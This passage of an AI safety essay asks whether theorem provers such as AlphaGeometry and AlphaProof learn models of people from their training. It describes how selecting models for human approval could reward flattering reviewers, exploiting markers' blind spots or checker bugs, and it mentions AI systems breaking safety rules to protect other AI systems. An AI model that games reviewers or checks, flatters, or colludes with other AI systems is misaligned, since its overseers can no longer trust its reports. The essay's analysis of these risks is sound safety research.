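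The post's best example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. Even this program might fail a strict reading of the test, since octopuses might never have invented Go. The test seems to allow people to choose the task, as long as the data contain nothing else about them.

AlphaGeometry nearly passes on the same terms. Its language model is small, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and it started with no knowledge of any human language. The word "excentre" is an arbitrary label to it. The most it could learn about people from its training data is which geometric objects its makers considered worth constructing. No example mentions a person or indicates that someone will read the proof. Such a model is very unlikely to represent human minds.

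Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGeometry's random diagrams are a simple world of this kind.

A prover might also learn about the outside world through its hardware. Davidad argues that it can't, because a deterministic calculation gives the same result wherever it runs, so a system inside it can learn only from its inputs. Commenters objected that rounding errors can reveal how a computer divides up a sum, and that events such as cosmic rays can alter its memory.

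Davidad replied that large computing clusters have between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 days of computing on Google's AI chips, or 1.9 million device-hours. Even at the highest rate, training of that length would average 0.04 faults. Rounding errors are more common, but they carry information about computers rather than people.

AlphaProof's training data are a much more obvious source of information about people. Hubert and colleagues first trained its 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Textbook writers warn readers about common misunderstandings, and programmers leave comments for each other and write software for people to use. These data would look very different if octopuses had written them, so AlphaProof clearly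 fails davidad's test.

One can reasonably infer from AlphaGeometry's training data that it has no useful model of people, but one can't infer this about AlphaProof from its data. AlphaProof may still lack such a model, because its later reinforcement learning rewarded only success in Lean. That training did not push the network to develop knowledge of people and may have caused some of it to fade.

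Many other provers rely even more on human language. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Kimina-Prover alternates between ordinary language and pieces of Lean while it reasons, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also combines informal and formal reasoning. Some geometry provers now use language models trained on human text too. AlphaGeometry2 includes Gemini models, and Zhao and colleagues' InternGeometry is built around a general language model.

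| Prover | What its model learned from | What this could reveal about people |
|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Its own statements, built from axioms | Almost nothing |
| AlphaGeometry | Random diagrams, built from a human list of constructions | Which geometric objects people study |
| AlphaProof | Code, mathematical text, human proofs, translated problems and its own proofs | How people explain, program and pose problems |
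| Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | General human text, then informal and formal mathematics | Potentially a great deal, including how people think and argue |

The systems near the top of this table, which learned least about people, are also the most limited. Minimo proves only elementary facts, and AlphaGeometry works only on plane geometry. Kumar and Garrabrant feared this loss in performance.

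### Keeping the knowledge but removing the motive

More recent proposals accept that an AI will learn from human text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) agrees with Kumar and Garrabrant that imitating people is dangerous, since an AI could inherit and amplify their worst traits. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation may already explain some misbehaviour, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. This behaviour doesn't help with any task a user has set, so imitation of human drives is a plausible but unproven explanation.

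Both works recommend an alternative called Scientist AI, which predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. In training, it would treat a sentence from the internet as something a person claimed or wanted, not as an example to imitate. It could forecast how an action would change the world, but it wouldn't be rewarded for causing that change. Developers could use it for safety research, which Hubinger thought a STEM AI couldn't do, or to check the actions of other AI systems.

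If this works, a system could contain a lot of information about people without having the goal of manipulating them. But it would not automatically make current provers safe, because reinforcement learning does reward them for achieving a particular result, a proof that Lean accepts.

### Can selection teach a prover to please people?

The best argument that human guidance is harmless is that selection sets a goal without supplying knowledge. Keeping the version that solves the most olympiad problems wouldn't favour one that understands people, because understanding people doesn't help a prover find an auxiliary point. Picking the best of 100 versions also conveys at most 6.6 bits of information, far too little to describe human psychology to a system that knows nothing about it.

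This argument is convincing for AlphaGeometry but much weaker for a prover that began as a general language model, because selection only has to bring out abilities the model has already learned from human text. Six bits are too few to teach a system how to flatter a reviewer, but they are enough to pick out the one version in 64 that already does.

Repeatedly selecting models for approval could reward anything that earns it. If a team keeps choosing the model whose written proofs get the highest marks, it will favour correct arguments, but also a confident tone, a familiar style and gaps where markers rarely look. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. There is evidence of a similar effect in chatbots. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that they tend to be more sycophantic than truthful after developers tune them to human preferences.

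Proofs written in ordinary language are open to this problem. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result in 2025, it described olympiad solutions as "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs" (quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Expert markers are hard to fool, but they can miss errors, and a model trained on their marks could gradually learn which ones they miss.

A proof checker removes most of these opportunities. In the transport example, the problem began when the AI raised the share of bad designs that passed review from 5% to 50%. A sound checker accepts no invalid proofs, however much the prover knows about people. A comment claiming that a step is obvious has no effect on Lean. So when a team rewards and selects provers by counting the proofs that Lean accepts, persuasive writing gives a prover no advantage.

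AlphaGeometry has a further safeguard, because a simple template turned its formal proofs into the English solutions that the coach marked. The language model could choose points to add to the diagram but had no control over the wording, so it couldn't make a weak argument sound better.

The protection covers only what the checker verifies. A prover can still exploit bugs in the test software, although it would be exploiting a program and not a person. If the system also translates the problem into Lean, someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original, and one that only looks faithful could pass. Human approval can also influence training through the choice of problems. In SGS, for example, the model that writes new problems could learn to write problems that the Guide scores highly, and the Guide's standards come from people.

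Relying on the checker alone could also let dangerous reasoning go unnoticed. If people judged how a prover reasons, as well as whether its proofs pass, they might catch such reasoning before it did any harm. But their feedback would give the prover much more information about how they think and what they look for, and developers have to weigh that against the better supervision.

Mathematics is unusual in allowing this choice. STEM AI is also meant for science and engineering, where no equivalent of Lean can check most results. No program can verify that a transport system will suit the people who use it, so reviewers would have to judge the designs, and the developers would again be selecting for the reviewers' approval.
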